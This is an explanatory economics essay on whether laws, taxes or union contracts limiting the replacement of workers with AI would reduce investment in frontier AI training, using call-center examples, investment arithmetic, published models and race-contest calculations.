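# Would Limits on Replacing Workers with AI Slow Investment in Frontier AI?

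## How replacing workers could pay for frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day and the work of training their successors. It needs enormous numbers of chips and large data centers to hold them. In Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?*, Stefan Hepp puts the capital spending of the five biggest cloud-computing companies, which is money spent on long-lived assets (here mainly data centers and chips), at about $380 billion in 2025 and expects it to roughly double in 2026.

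Companies spend this much partly because they expect customers to pay for AI that does work those customers now pay people to do. If that expectation affects how much they spend, a law, tax or union contract that stops employers from replacing workers with AI would reduce funding for the next generation of models. A rule written to protect jobs might therefore slow the development of more capable AI, intentionally or not.

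That possibility interests people with different aims. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that a wiser and better coordinated civilization would probably hold back AI capabilities a good deal. For anyone persuaded by it, a job rule that also slows frontier AI has a second benefit. Opponents of such rules see the same effect as a drawback. Reason's *Democrats Are Proposing a 'Robot Tax' To Save Jobs From AI* (2025) warned that the tax would slow innovation, and Gulf Today's *Taxing artificial intelligence would be a big mistake* (2026) compared slowing the introduction of AI to delaying electrification in the 1880s. But a job rule would slow frontier AI by this route only if money lost at the customer's end led, through several steps, to less training at the developer's end.

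### From a wage bill to a training run

An employer that replaces workers with AI could spend some of the money it saves on wages on AI services. The AI company can use that revenue, and the revenue it expects in future, to finance capital spending and compute commitments, which provide the capacity to train new models. Compute is the computing capacity that companies use to train models, run experiments and serve customers. A compute commitment is a contract to pay for future capacity, sometimes even if the buyer doesn't use it.

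Suppose a call center has 200 agents who handle 2 million customer contacts a year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Customer Service Representatives* gives median US pay for the job as $39,680 a year in May 2023. With later raises, benefits and payroll taxes, a reasonable estimate is $50,000 per agent. The annual labor cost is then $10 million, or $5 per contact.

Now the center buys an AI system that handles half the contacts at $3 each. It needs 100 fewer agents, so its wage bill falls by $5 million while its spending on AI rises by $3 million, and it keeps the other $2 million. AI systems may also appeal to the center because, as Tawil (2026) points out in *The AI Labor Debate*, they work at any hour, never unionize and need no health insurance.

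The AI company can charge only so much, because the center has other ways to get the work done. Gartner (2026), a business research firm, predicts that resolving a customer's problem with generative AI will cost more than $3 by 2030, which is more than many offshore human agents cost. At that price, the center might send the calls abroad instead. Competition among AI companies could also push the price far down. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) observes that computers took over much clerical work, yet US business investment in computer equipment and software peaked at around 4 percent of GDP because computing became so cheap. If the AI system charged 10 cents per contact, the same 100 jobs would disappear, but the AI company would collect only $100,000 a year. The displaced wages are therefore closer to an upper limit on AI revenue than to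 an estimate of it.

At $3 per contact, the AI company has $3 million in new annual revenue, though a software firm between the call center and the model's developer may keep a share. The company also has a reason to revise its forecast. If it expects a thousand similar centers to follow, it will plan for $3 billion a year, and it has to arrange the computing capacity before those customers arrive. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that building and reserving data centers takes a year or two, so a company that overestimates its growth by one year can go bankrupt. Anthropic also owes much of its future compute bill regardless of usage, while many of its customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026).

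A credible proposal to limit replacing workers with AI could change the forecast, and therefore next year's orders, before it blocks any sales. But contracts the AI company has already signed do not shrink when the law passes.

Amodei illustrated the last link, from revenue to training, with a toy model whose numbers he called stylized. A company spends $100 billion a year on compute. Half of it serves customers and brings in $150 billion of revenue, and the other half trains new models, leaving $50 billion of profit. Scaled down to the call center's $3 million, that makes $1 million for serving the center, $1 million for training and $1 million of profit. Handing AI half the work covered by a $10 million wage bill would therefore fund $1 million a year of training. If a law forbade the replacement and nothing else changed, that training money would be lost.

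The training figure could easily be higher. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, said in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* that $10 spent on serving customers can now bring in $50, and that the company can put all of the difference into training. At that ratio, the company would spend $600,000 of the call center's $3 million on serving it and have up to $2.4 million left for new models.

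Amodei also explained why AI companies do not devote all their compute to training. Without revenue from customers, he said, they "couldn't raise money", sign compute deals or buy more compute the following year. Patel said that rules keeping companies from releasing their best models would slow revenue growth and reduce the companies' ability to outbid others for compute. A rule against selling AI as a replacement for workers might have a similar effect, though Patel did not discuss that case. Amodei runs one of these companies and Patel studies them for a living, so both know the finances well. They explained how lower revenue would reduce training, but neither estimated by how much.

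### Who pays for compute

The call center's fee is one source of money among several, and some of the others have little to do with replacing anyone.

The big cloud companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own much of the hardware. Through 2024, the largest technology companies covered most of their capital spending with cash from their operations, including advertising and online retail, according to Chicago Booth. AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and mostly rent it (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). They pay the rent from sales and from money that investors give them for shares. Anthropic filed a *Form S-1* (2026) in October for its first sale of shares to the public. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are Anthropic's suppliers, investors, customers and competitors all at once (Forlini, *Anthropic plans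 to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, 2026). Profits from search advertising can therefore help pay for AI training without any money from replacing workers, such as call center staff.

Lenders supply a growing share of the funding. Insurance Journal (2026) put the cost of the data centers needed for the AI boom at more than $3 trillion, too much for even the largest technology companies to cover with their own cash. Some of the borrowing is ordinary corporate bonds. BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) describes another common arrangement, in which a separate company borrows to build a data center, leases it to a cloud company for a long term, and uses the lease payments to repay the debt. Smaller cloud providers often need a customer before they can borrow. Patel said they use the customer's signed commitment to raise the money in the credit markets.

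Even a lender that knows nothing about call centers depends partly on demand for AI to be repaid. Hepp lists regulation among the things that could weaken that demand. He was writing about a proposal to let the US government shut down the most powerful models. A limit on replacing workers would also affect lenders by weakening demand for AI, if it were broad enough for them to notice.

The same chips can often serve customers or train models. According to Epoch AI's reading of reported figures, OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between serving its products and research. Research includes much more than the final training runs of new models, which Epoch AI found to be a small share of research spending at the three companies it examined. Google and Meta use only part of their compute for frontier AI and the rest for cloud services and other internal uses, according to Epoch AI's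 *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*. The chips are also not perfectly interchangeable. The chief executive of Rebellions, a chip company, says that training and serving call for different chips (Athow and Hale, 2026, *‘Those two jobs need different physics’*). He has a commercial interest in that view, but specialized hardware would make it harder to move capacity between the two.

Where computing capacity can move between customers and research, lost sales could at first leave more of it for research. In Amodei's account, a company chooses how much compute to buy, and demand then determines how much of it goes to customers. If demand is lower than expected, research gets more than its planned half, so the company trains stronger models but loses money. Suppose a law blocks the call center's purchase after the AI company has rented the chips. The company can use those chips for experiments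 this year, but it has $3 million less to rent chips with next year. PYMNTS's *The AI Boom's Second Act* raises a different possibility, that when funding tightens AI companies will ration training runs and put paying customers ahead of research. Which of these happens probably depends on how much cash the company has and how long the shortfall lasts.

### Substitution and augmentation

Labor substitution is using AI to do work an employer would otherwise pay a person to do, so that the employer keeps or hires fewer people. Augmentation is using AI to help workers do more or better work while keeping their jobs. A contributor to *Navigating the Future of Work* (2024) ties substitution to a machine's design, arguing that one that closely imitates humans substitutes for labor and tends to push wages down.

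Whether software replaces workers depends only partly on its design, however. Suppose the invented call center buys software that drafts replies, so that each agent can handle twice as many contacts. If customers have been giving up after long waits, the center can keep all 200 agents and answer everyone. If the number of contacts is fixed, it can dismiss 100 agents and still handle them all. The software is the same in both cases, and the AI company may charge the same amount for it. Tawil gives a simpler example of job losses, in which a shop replaces four cashiers with four checkout kiosks and one employee to oversee them. Productivity per worker rises and employment falls, which he thinks is likely wherever demand for the product is relatively fixed.

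Employers often expand some workers' roles while replacing others with AI. In a survey of 321 customer service leaders, Gartner (2026) found that 85 percent were expanding the responsibilities of their human agents, while 31 percent had made or were planning layoffs of frontline staff because of AI. Those shares total 116 percent, so at least 16 percent of the leaders were in both groups. The layoff figure leaves out employers that cut staff by not replacing people who quit, which is also substitution.

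Noahpinion's *Why trying to "shape" AI innovation to protect workers is a bad idea* argues that no economist knows how to predict which technologies will augment workers and which will replace them. That is a serious problem for a law that sorts products in advance. It matters less for a law based on what employers do afterwards, though enforcing one would still require establishing why a job disappeared.

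### Kinds of limit

A substitution limit is any law, tax, court rule or labor agreement that forbids, delays or raises the cost of labor substitution. The main types are:

- Bans on replacement in named jobs forbid employers to use AI in place of, say, a nurse or a call center agent.
- Requirements for a human decision-maker let AI prepare a decision but oblige a person to make it.
- Notice and disclosure rules oblige an employer to tell workers or the government when AI is replacing jobs.
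- Dismissal protection makes it slow or expensive to fire a worker whose tasks AI can do.
- Collective agreements are contracts in which an employer accepts restrictions on AI that a union has bargained for.
- Automation taxes charge a firm for replacing labor with machines or software, and token taxes charge for the amount of text or other data that an AI model processes.

A ban removes the whole $3 million sale to the call center. A notice rule may only delay it by some months. Dismissal protection keeps current agents in their jobs but may let the center shrink as people leave on their own. The center gains $2 million a year by replacing 100 agents, so an automation tax makes replacement unprofitable only if it exceeds $20,000 per job per year. A token tax applies whether the center dismisses its agents or gives them better AI tools.

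Tax proposals vary widely in strength. City Journal's *"Pro-Worker AI" Means Deregulation* contrasts two of them. The economist Daron Acemoglu and his coauthors would tax hiring and training workers at the same marginal rate as investment in equipment and software, while Senator Bernie Sanders wants a "robot tax" on large corporations. Older rules can also limit the replacement of workers. Tawil lists regulations that protect licensed professionals among the obstacles to full automation.

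Substitution limits differ from direct limits on AI development, such as caps on the compute a company may use for training, pauses in training, and bans on new data centers, which Patel sees becoming more common in US states. A ban on data centers reduces the supply of compute regardless of demand or who is paying. A substitution limit still lets companies build and train as much as they can afford, so it can slow them only by reducing their revenue or expected revenue, and only if that loss carries through every later step between revenue and AI development.

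### What the answer depends on

Whether real limits would cut training as the hypothetical ban did depends on how much of what customers now pay for AI is for replacing workers, and how much more of this revenue investors expect. It also depends on how closely spending on compute follows revenue, since cloud companies have other profits and AI companies sign contracts years ahead. The effect would vary with how many sales the limits blocked, how many of those AI companies could win back by selling for permitted uses, and how much AI use or investment moved to places the limits don't cover. Even if spending fell, the cut could come from serving customers rather than training new models.

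## The case that limits would slow investment

Few people have argued outright that protecting jobs would slow frontier AI. Most proposals to tax automation have other aims. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, traces the debate to two older questions about robots: whether tax systems favor machines over workers, and how governments should respond when displaced workers earn less and pay less tax. Even the warnings from Reason and Gulf Today were about innovation in general and the spread of AI, not frontier models in particular.

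The most direct argument for reducing profit-seeking investment in AI is in an essay from about April 2023, *Reducing profit motivations in AI development*. Its author thought profit was at the core of the race between AI companies, and suggested taxing profits from AI or making it hard to use advanced models in commercial products. The author also asked readers how feasible tax rates of 20 percent and 80 percent would be. These measures would affect AI that helps workers as much as AI that replaces them, so a limit on replacing workers is a narrower way to reduce the profit motive. The author also worried that if only one country acted, the race would continue elsewhere.

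In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof notes that taxing AI use would slow the cycle of revenue, investment and research. The blogger still prefers to cap the compute that companies use for research, since lower revenue affects capabilities only indirectly. To slow job losses, the post recommends a separate tax on AI use that rises with the model's capability. If it worked, that tax would fall most heavily on the models whose sales pay for frontier training. But companies could avoid a high rate by running models whose weights anyone can download.

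The strongest case therefore has to draw on several arguments made for other purposes, starting with the basic arithmetic of investment.

### When a data center stops being worth building

Suppose a data center costs $50 billion, lasts five years and earns $15 billion a year after running costs. The earnings add up to $75 billion, but money that arrives later is worth less, because investors could have earned a return on it elsewhere. If they require 12 percent a year, they divide the first year's earnings by 1.12, the second year's by 1.12 twice, and so on. The adjusted earnings total about $54 billion, so the project is worth about $4 billion more than it costs.

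If a substitution limit cuts those earnings by 10 percent, the data center is worth less than $49 billion and the company would lose money by building it. A fall of about 7.5 percent would be enough to wipe out the profit. A better project that earns $25 billion a year is worth $90 billion and would still cover its cost if earnings fell by 40 percent. The table gives each project's value under several kinds of limit. A value below $50 billion means a loss.

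| Effect of the limit on earnings | Project earning $15 billion a year | Project earning $25 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | $54.1 billion | $90.1 billion |
| 10 percent lower every year | $48.7 billion | $81.1 billion |
| 40 percent lower every year | $32.4 billion | $54.1 billion |
| 10 percent lower from the third year on | $51.2 billion | $85.3 billion |
| Half of the first year's earnings lost | $47.4 billion | $79.0 billion |
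| Nothing earned in the first two years | $28.7 billion | $47.9 billion |

A limit's effect on investment depends heavily on its timing. If a law takes effect two years after the data center opens, even the weaker project is still worth building. But a rule that only delays customers can make that project not worth building, because the chips age while the company waits.

The same arithmetic applies to a law that might never pass. If investors see a one-in-four chance of a law that would cut earnings by 40 percent, expected earnings fall by 10 percent, which is enough to stop the weaker project. Investors might also demand a higher return for the added risk. At a required return of 16 percent instead of 12, the same $15 billion a year is worth about $49 billion, too little to justify the project even if expected earnings don't fall.

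Earnings can also fall by a larger percentage than revenue. Suppose the weaker data center takes in $20 billion a year and spends $5 billion on electricity, staff and other running costs, leaving $15 billion in earnings. If it loses 10 percent of its revenue, or $2 billion, and cannot cut its running costs, its earnings fall by about 13 percent.

A limit would first cancel the projects closest to breaking even, so its effect on total spending depends on how many planned projects are in that position. A limit that removed a tenth of earnings would cancel very little if most projects look like the stronger one, but even a small limit could have a large effect if many look like the weaker one. The same logic underlies the market-size effect, which is the tendency of firms to invest more in developing products with larger expected markets. Economists have measured this effect in other industries.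 The argument applies mainly to new orders, because a company that has already spent the $50 billion is much better off earning $13.5 billion a year than closing the building.

A data center earns nothing from customers while it trains models. Its value depends on what the finished models will earn later, which is harder to predict. Because the company has to wait longer for its money, a threat to future sales could discourage spending on training more than spending on capacity that already has customers. This is a reason to expect limits to slow investment in frontier AI in particular, though a company that sees better models as its only way to survive might cut everything else first.

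Several years of lower demand for compute might also slow hardware progress, because chipmakers improve partly by producing at scale. This argument comes from felipecalerof, who makes it about caps on research compute and is unsure how large the effect would be. If it holds, a long period of reduced revenue would differ from a six-month pause in training, because chips keep improving during a pause and developers can catch up quickly afterwards.

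### What employers will pay to replace workers

How much a limit could reduce those earnings depends on the AI's price. An employer has no reason to pay more for a replacement than the worker costs. Lehr and Restrepo (2025) built an economic model around that ceiling in *The Price of Intelligence*. Lehr works at the International Monetary Fund. Restrepo is at Yale and sits on an economic advisory council at Anthropic.

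In the model, one company controls an AI that does a job exactly as well as people do, so the AI's work sells at the going wage. The company's profit on each unit of work is the wage minus the cost of running the AI. But each unit it sells adds to the supply of that work and lowers the wage it can charge, so the company sells less than it could.

Lehr and Restrepo applied the model to 525 US occupations, assuming that AI could do the work for half the cost of labor. An AI company that cared only about profit would at first charge about 32 percent more than its costs. If an employer used to pay $100 for a piece of work, the AI would cost $50 to run and sell for about $66. Workers who stayed in the occupation would have to accept the same $66. As workers moved to other jobs, at an assumed 4 percent a year, the company would face less competition and its markup would rise toward 50 percent.

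The old wage limits the price of each piece of work, but total revenue can still exceed the old wage bill if customers buy much more when the price falls. Lehr and Restrepo assume that they do. On their numbers, the AI would do about two and a half times as much work as people did before, and its revenue would be around 1.7 times what employers had paid in wages. In a call center with a fixed number of contacts, the old wage bill would remain the limit on revenue.

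Their equations also imply that a fairly small tax could sharply reduce AI profits. Suppose a tax adds $10 to the $50 cost of each piece of work. The company would raise its price to about $75, sell a little over half as much as before, and lose almost half of its profit from that occupation. The profit falls so much because the tax takes a large share of a $16 margin and drives away customers. Lehr and Restrepo did not work out this case, and the result depends heavily on how customers respond to price. But it shows how a tax worth a tenth of the wage could matter to an investor, and a ban would remove the profit entirely.

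The model is least reliable where AI companies compete. Lehr and Restrepo find that with more sellers, the price moves closer to the cost of running the AI. A limit would then remove less profit, but companies would also have less to spend on new AI models even without a limit. Wages also don't limit the price of AI that creates something people could never make, such as a new protein that the AI company licenses to medical laboratories, and a substitution limit would not affect those sales.

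Lehr and Restrepo themselves argue against taxing AI where a few companies control it. Such companies already limit supply to keep prices up, which protects workers at the expense of customers, and a tax would reduce supply further. They leave existential risk out of their analysis, so they don't consider whether slower investment might be a benefit.

### Why employers might buy too much AI

Much of the demand for AI could come from employers who would be better off if they all bought less. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models an industry whose workers are also its customers. When a firm replaces a worker with AI, the worker has less to spend, and some of the lost spending would have gone to the firm's competitors.

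In one example, an industry has seven identical firms. A task costs one firm $100 in wages, and AI can do it for $30, so replacing the worker saves the firm $70. The worker recovers $30 of the lost $100 through a new job or benefits. The worker would have spent half of the remaining $70 on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 in sales. The seven firms share that loss equally, so the firm that replaced the worker loses only $5 and comes out $65 ahead, while its six rivals lose a total of $30.

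The firm doesn't automate everything because the cost of fitting AI into its work rises with each task. In this example, the next task costs $1 to automate when the firm has automated 1 percent of its tasks, $2 at 2 percent, and so on. Each firm continues until that cost reaches its $65 gain, at 65 percent of its tasks. If the seven firms decided together, they would count the full $35 loss in sales and stop at 35 percent.

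Each task a firm automates saves it *s* and costs the industry *ℓ* in sales. With *N* firms and an integration cost that rises at rate *k*, each firm automates a share (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k* of its tasks, while the best share for the firms as a group is (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*. More competition widens the gap because each firm bears a smaller part of the lost sales. A monopolist would bear the whole loss and therefore automate the best share.

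Even if the firms know all this, each still gains $65 by automating the next task, before the cost of integrating it, whatever the other six do. If the others hold back, the firm keeps the savings while they share the loss. It suffers from their layoffs if they automate, and holding back itself would only forfeit its own savings. In the model, owners and workers both end up worse off than if every firm had stopped automating at 35 percent.

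An automation tax of $30 per task would charge each firm for the losses it causes the other six. Each firm's gain per task would fall from $65 to $35, and it would stop automating at 35 percent. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compare this tax with five other policies and conclude that only the automation tax fully corrects the problem. A tax on profits takes the same share of whatever a firm earns, so it doesn't change the most profitable amount of automation. Universal basic income gives customers more to spend, but it gives them the same amount however many workers a firm replaces. Retraining reduces the lost spending, and giving workers a share of profits makes each firm bear more of the loss, but neither fully corrects the problem in the cases Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider realistic. Private bargains also fall short, because a firm's workers can't bargain on behalf of its rivals,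 and an agreement among the firms would fail because each could gain by breaking it.

The six policies don't include a legal cap on replacement, but in the same model, a cap of 35 percent would reduce automation as much as the tax, provided the government knew the right number.

The model includes no AI company, and the $30 is simply a cost. If an AI company received that money, the tax would cut its sales per 100 tasks by 46 percent, from $1,950 to $1,050. If a data center served only customers like these and its earnings fell in proportion, even the project earning $25 billion a year would no longer cover its cost. Extending the result to frontier training is an inference, because Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas study how much firms use AI, not its development.

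In discussing the model's limits, they write that AI investments are largely irreversible, which strengthens the case for acting early. They mean investments by firms that adopt AI, but an AI developer can't easily recover the cost of a data center either, so its backers have a reason to wait if a tax seems likely. They also suggest that firms racing to automate may put too much money into AI that replaces workers and too little into AI that helps workers. A tax might then change what developers build. If developers moved the same money into tools for workers, frontier AI would not necessarily slow down.

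The argument for a tax also depends on displaced workers staying poorer. If they moved into better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little, and the right policy in the model would be a subsidy, which would increase AI sales. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this unlikely, because workers displaced in the past suffered large, lasting income losses. They acknowledge that job losses from AI are not yet large enough to make the trap easy to detect, and that a tax in one country could push automation abroad.

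Lehr and Restrepo reach the opposite view on taxation mainly because they study a market in which one AI company sells too little, rather than one in which many employers buy too much, as Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas do. Both models still imply that a tax would reduce the amount of AI that employers buy, which is what an investor would care about.

### From job losses to a ban on research

Job losses could also slow frontier AI through politics. In *Automation and Its Discontents*, a paper in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, Sterri and Skjelbred look for a way to win a lasting international ban on frontier research, which they think humanity may need to survive. Other philosophers had proposed using AI accidents to build support for a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that a suitable accident will come in time, and expect companies to explain away a small one as a technical glitch. Mass unemployment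 would be harder to explain away, and they think it could unite labor unions with small businesses and employers' organizations that also feel threatened. They also think labor movements could pressure many governments at once.

Limits that protect jobs may weaken this pressure. Sterri and Skjelbred's plan relies on people losing work quickly. If displacement is slow, workers have time to move to other industries, governments can placate them with small concessions, and those who lose out may blame themselves. They list labor protections, taxes on AI use and universal basic income as policies that reduce the harm to workers, and suggest that supporters of a ban might oppose these policies in the short run or even favor faster automation. A successful limit on replacing workers could therefore reduce investment somewhat while making a ban less likely.

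The conflict is only partial, because Sterri and Skjelbred also think that people who did nothing to prevent automation would struggle to organize workers against AI. Campaigning for job protections could earn the trust that a later campaign for a ban would need, even if winning them reduced some of the anger. Sterri and Skjelbred acknowledge that the plan has serious risks, since rapid unemployment could bring authoritarian governments to power, make international cooperation harder and leave more skilled people willing to misuse AI.

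Sterri and Skjelbred also make the investment argument in passing, in reply to a possible objection that dangerous models will arrive before AI has replaced enough workers to cause a backlash. They argue that highly capable models need enormous investment, and that "money will dry up" unless investors expect a profit. Developers therefore have to release products along the way to show that the next round of spending will pay off.

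But Sterri and Skjelbred also argue that a ban on deploying AI would probably not stop research, because investors could keep funding it while they tried to get around the ban or turn the public against it. Both claims can be true if investment depends on how long investors expect the ban to last. A new data center is a poor investment if it has to sit idle until repeal, since even the stronger project in the table loses money if it earns nothing for two years. But a wealthy backer who expects repeal within a few years might still pay for research that uses chips the company already has. Sterri and Skjelbred warn that the models developed during the ban could reach the market all at once when it ended, causing a more sudden loss of jobs than gradual automation would have.

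## The case that investment would continue or move elsewhere

In Sterri and Skjelbred's argument, a wealthy backer keeps paying for research during a ban on AI products because the ban may end. Investors might also carry on after a limit on replacing workers blocked some sales, because they were pursuing something worth far more than those sales or feared that a rival would win if they stopped. AI companies might give their researchers the chips left idle by the lost sales, or move to a country without the limit. And if the limit made workers more expensive to employ, employers might want more AI than before.

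### A prize larger than today's wages

AI companies might earn money by inventing drugs, supplying armies or dominating new industries, and the wages of the workers AI could replace don't limit those earnings. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in a Brookings paper on taxation, describe a possible future in which AI systems produce most economic value and use a growing share of resources for purposes other than human consumption. An investor who gives that future even a modest chance might fund AI training even if limits kept companies from replacing call center workers.

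*Will artificial superintelligence kill us*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that companies pursue AI far beyond human ability, even if they believe it could cause extinction, because they know that stopping could give competitors an edge. It also mentions military advantage and suggests that older political leaders might push for rapid development in the hope of living longer. A government with those motives could pay for training even if it brought in no commercial revenue.

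A lasting limit that covered most jobs would also shrink the larger prize, because AI that produced most economic value would have to do much of the work people do now. But investors might expect any limit to collapse once AI became that capable. Korinek and Lockwood's paper is about how to tax an economy in which AI produces most of the value, and it is not evidence that investors are betting on one.

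### How a race affects spending

A simple contest shows how much the size of the prize matters. Two companies compete for a prize worth 100, and each company's chance of winning equals its share of their total spending. Neither company gets its spending refunded, even if it wins.

If both companies spend 25, each has an even chance of winning 100, for an expected profit of 25. If one raised its spending to 26, its chance of winning would rise to 26/51, which would add about 0.98 to its expected winnings but cost 1. Cutting its spending to 24 would save 1 but lower its expected winnings by about 1.02. Both companies therefore stay at 25.

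Economists call this a Tullock contest. *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (Díaz-García, Paarporn and Marden, 2026) gives the solution for any number of contestants. When two companies have equal costs but value the prize at *v*₁ and *v*₂, the first spends *v*₁²*v*₂/(*v*₁ + *v*₂)². If both value the prize equally, each spends a quarter of that value.

Suppose a substitution limit cuts the prize from 100 to 80 for both companies. Each then spends 20 instead of 25, so total spending falls by a fifth. Both companies slow down without any agreement because winning is worth less to each, contrary to the common claim that no AI company can slow down while its rivals keep going. The larger-prize argument fits the same model. If the companies also hoped for another 900 from inventions or military contracts, the same loss of 20 would reduce each company's spending only from 250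 to 245, or 2 percent.

If the limit applies to only one company, that company spends about 19.8 and its rival about 24.7. The restricted company cuts almost exactly as much as it would if both were restricted, and its chance of winning falls from 50 to 44 percent. Total spending falls by 11 percent, compared with 20 percent when both are restricted.

The unrestricted rival also cuts its spending slightly, because it can stay ahead of a weaker opponent for less. *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance* (2024) describes it as common wisdom that both sides make less effort in unequal contests. Its data supported that prediction for the weaker contestants but not for the stronger ones, so the rival's small cut is uncertain.

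It also disappears when there are more companies. If two companies are based in the country that passes the limit and a third is abroad, the formulas from Díaz-García and colleagues give the results in the lower half of the table.

| Contest | Each home company spends | Foreign company spends | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One home company, no limit | 25.0 | 25.0 | 50.0 |
| One home company, limit everywhere | 20.0 | 20.0 | 40.0 |
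| One home company, limit at home only | 19.8 | 24.7 | 44.4 |
| Two home companies, no limit | 22.2 | 22.2 | 66.7 |
| Two home companies, limit everywhere | 17.8 | 17.8 | 53.3 |
| Two home companies, limit at home only | 16.3 | 24.5 | 57.1 |

With two home companies, a national limit makes the foreign company spend 10 percent more. Before the limit, the home companies together spent twice as much as it did, so an extra dollar added little to its chance of winning. An extra dollar adds more once they cut back. Total spending still falls by 14 percent, because the home companies cut more than the foreign company adds. A government might accept that result if it cares mainly about the worldwide pace of AI, but not if it cares mainly about staying ahead.

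A severe limit could drive a company out of the race. With three companies, if a limit halved the prize for just one, that company would spend nothing and the other two would spend 25 each.

The model assumes that every company can raise as much money as it wants. Suppose instead that each of two companies can raise only 15. Both would like to spend more than that whether the prize is 100 or 80, so cutting the prize doesn't change their spending. But if lost sales also reduced the amount each could raise from 15 to 12, spending would fall by a fifth. A limit can therefore slow a company that is short of cash by reducing its current revenue, even if its long-term expectations are unchanged. Amodei's remark that companies without revenue couldn't raise money suggests that this constraint is real.

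### Moving abroad

Critics of AI taxes expect AI companies to move abroad. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026), from the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, argues that a US tax on computing power would send investment elsewhere without hindering AI development worldwide. It reports that AI firms are already looking abroad for data center sites as US officials resist new construction, with Brazil and Mexico the newest hotspots and the United Arab Emirates a long-standing contender. The economist Brian Albrecht, in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (2026), expects training runs to go to Canada, the Gulf states or anywhere else with cheap electricity and low taxes. Adam Michel, in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, also expects development to move offshore.

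All three are writing about taxes on computing, which a company can avoid by computing somewhere else. A limit on replacing workers usually applies where the employer is. If US law forbade the call center to replace its agents, replacing them would still be illegal if the model ran in Canada. The threat of moving data centers is therefore a strong objection to a compute tax but a weak one to a ban on replacement. Its strength against a token tax is somewhere in between. Raghuram Rajan, in Chicago Booth Review's *How Taxing AI Could Save Jobs*, says that a US tax on the tokens firms use would have to cover foreign providers, whose sales are harder to track, though he thinks the problem is solvable.

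The work that AI companies' customers do can move abroad even when moving the data center doesn't help. In *Some rough notes on AI policy*, the blogger segyges argues that banning AI from a job in the United States would make American products uncompetitive with those of foreign firms that automate. The blogger cites US carmakers, which had strong labor protections and lost ground to Japanese rivals with more automated factories.

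A foreign competitor could handle the call center's calls with AI and sell the service to American companies, so the 100 US jobs would disappear anyway. If the competitor bought its AI from the same developer at the same price, the developer would still collect its $3 million. A limit that pushes work abroad could therefore neither protect jobs nor reduce the money for training. Limits on in-person work would be harder to escape, because a hospital can't as easily send its nursing abroad.

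Researchers might leave too. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, a forum post of short fictional scenarios, describes the United States shutting down its AI companies. Some researchers move to India and Australia, work continues in China, and within one to four years AI is as advanced as before but spread among countries that care less about safety. The story is meant to illustrate a pattern, not to forecast events. A shutdown is also far harsher than a substitution limit, under which US laboratories could stay open and researchers would have less reason to leave.

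### Idle chips and engineers

Some people who want to halt frontier research expect job protection to speed it up. They think governments are more likely to pass a patchwork of rules keeping AI out of particular jobs than a moratorium on training. Those rules would move chips and skilled people from customer products into research. The public would lose useful services, such as self-driving cars, while the work these critics consider most dangerous got more resources. They would give up those services for a real halt, but they don't believe job rules would bring one. A badly aimed law might also be hard to replace with a better one later.

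The argument that investment would continue or move elsewhere relies on the difference between limiting the use of AI and limiting its development. Koonin draws the same distinction in a paper on AI regulation, considers rules on use feasible, and notes that governments have begun to adopt them.

A limit on replacing workers could increase or reduce the compute an AI company uses for training, depending on whether its owners accept a lower profit. In Amodei's stylized example, a company splits $100 billion of compute evenly between serving customers and training, and takes in $150 billion. If a limit blocked a fifth of its sales, $10 billion of compute would become idle. Assuming the chips suit both uses, the company could immediately raise training from $50 billion to $60 billion. Its revenue would fall to $120 billion, which still covers the whole compute bill, so it could keep training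 at that level if its owners accepted $20 billion of profit instead of $50 billion. If they insisted on the old ratio of revenue to compute, the company would cut its next compute order to $80 billion, and training, at half of that, would fall to $40 billion.

The critics' prediction is most plausible for a company with large profits, or with backers who care mainly about having the best model, and less plausible for one that already spends everything it can raise. Skilled people may also be harder to reassign than chips, since an engineer who connects AI to a call center's phone system may not know how to improve a training method.

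*Protectionism will Slow the Deployment of AI*, a forum post prompted by ChatGPT, makes the opposite prediction. Its author expects professionals who feel threatened by AI to win protection from a government staffed largely by people like themselves, and thinks the resulting rules will slow research as well as deployment, even if nobody designs them to. But the author's list of likely rules includes liability for companies that make models and licenses for developing AI, which restrict developers directly. The only clear substitution limits on the list are bans on AI in certain professions and stricter occupational licensing. In reply to a comment about competition with China, the author also suggests that big technology companies might tacitly agree not to replace lawyers while doing more military-style research, which would be the kind of redirection the critics fear.

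### Workers who cost more to keep

A limit could also increase demand for AI by making people more expensive to employ. Suppose AI costs the call center $5.20 per contact and an agent costs $5, so the center has no reason to buy AI. Then a new law makes dismissal slow and expensive, and the center estimates that this risk adds $5,000 a year to the cost of each new agent, or 50 cents per contact. If it needs to handle another 200,000 contacts a year, 20 new agents would cost $1.1 million and AI would cost $1.04 million. The center therefore keeps its existing agents and buys AI to handle the additional contacts.

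The argument applies only when AI and workers cost about the same. At $3 per contact, the center would choose AI for new work with or without the law, and the law would mainly save the jobs of existing agents. A ban on using AI for the work would also prevent the switch. But an automation tax charged only when firms replaced their own employees would favor a new call center that opened with AI and no agents.

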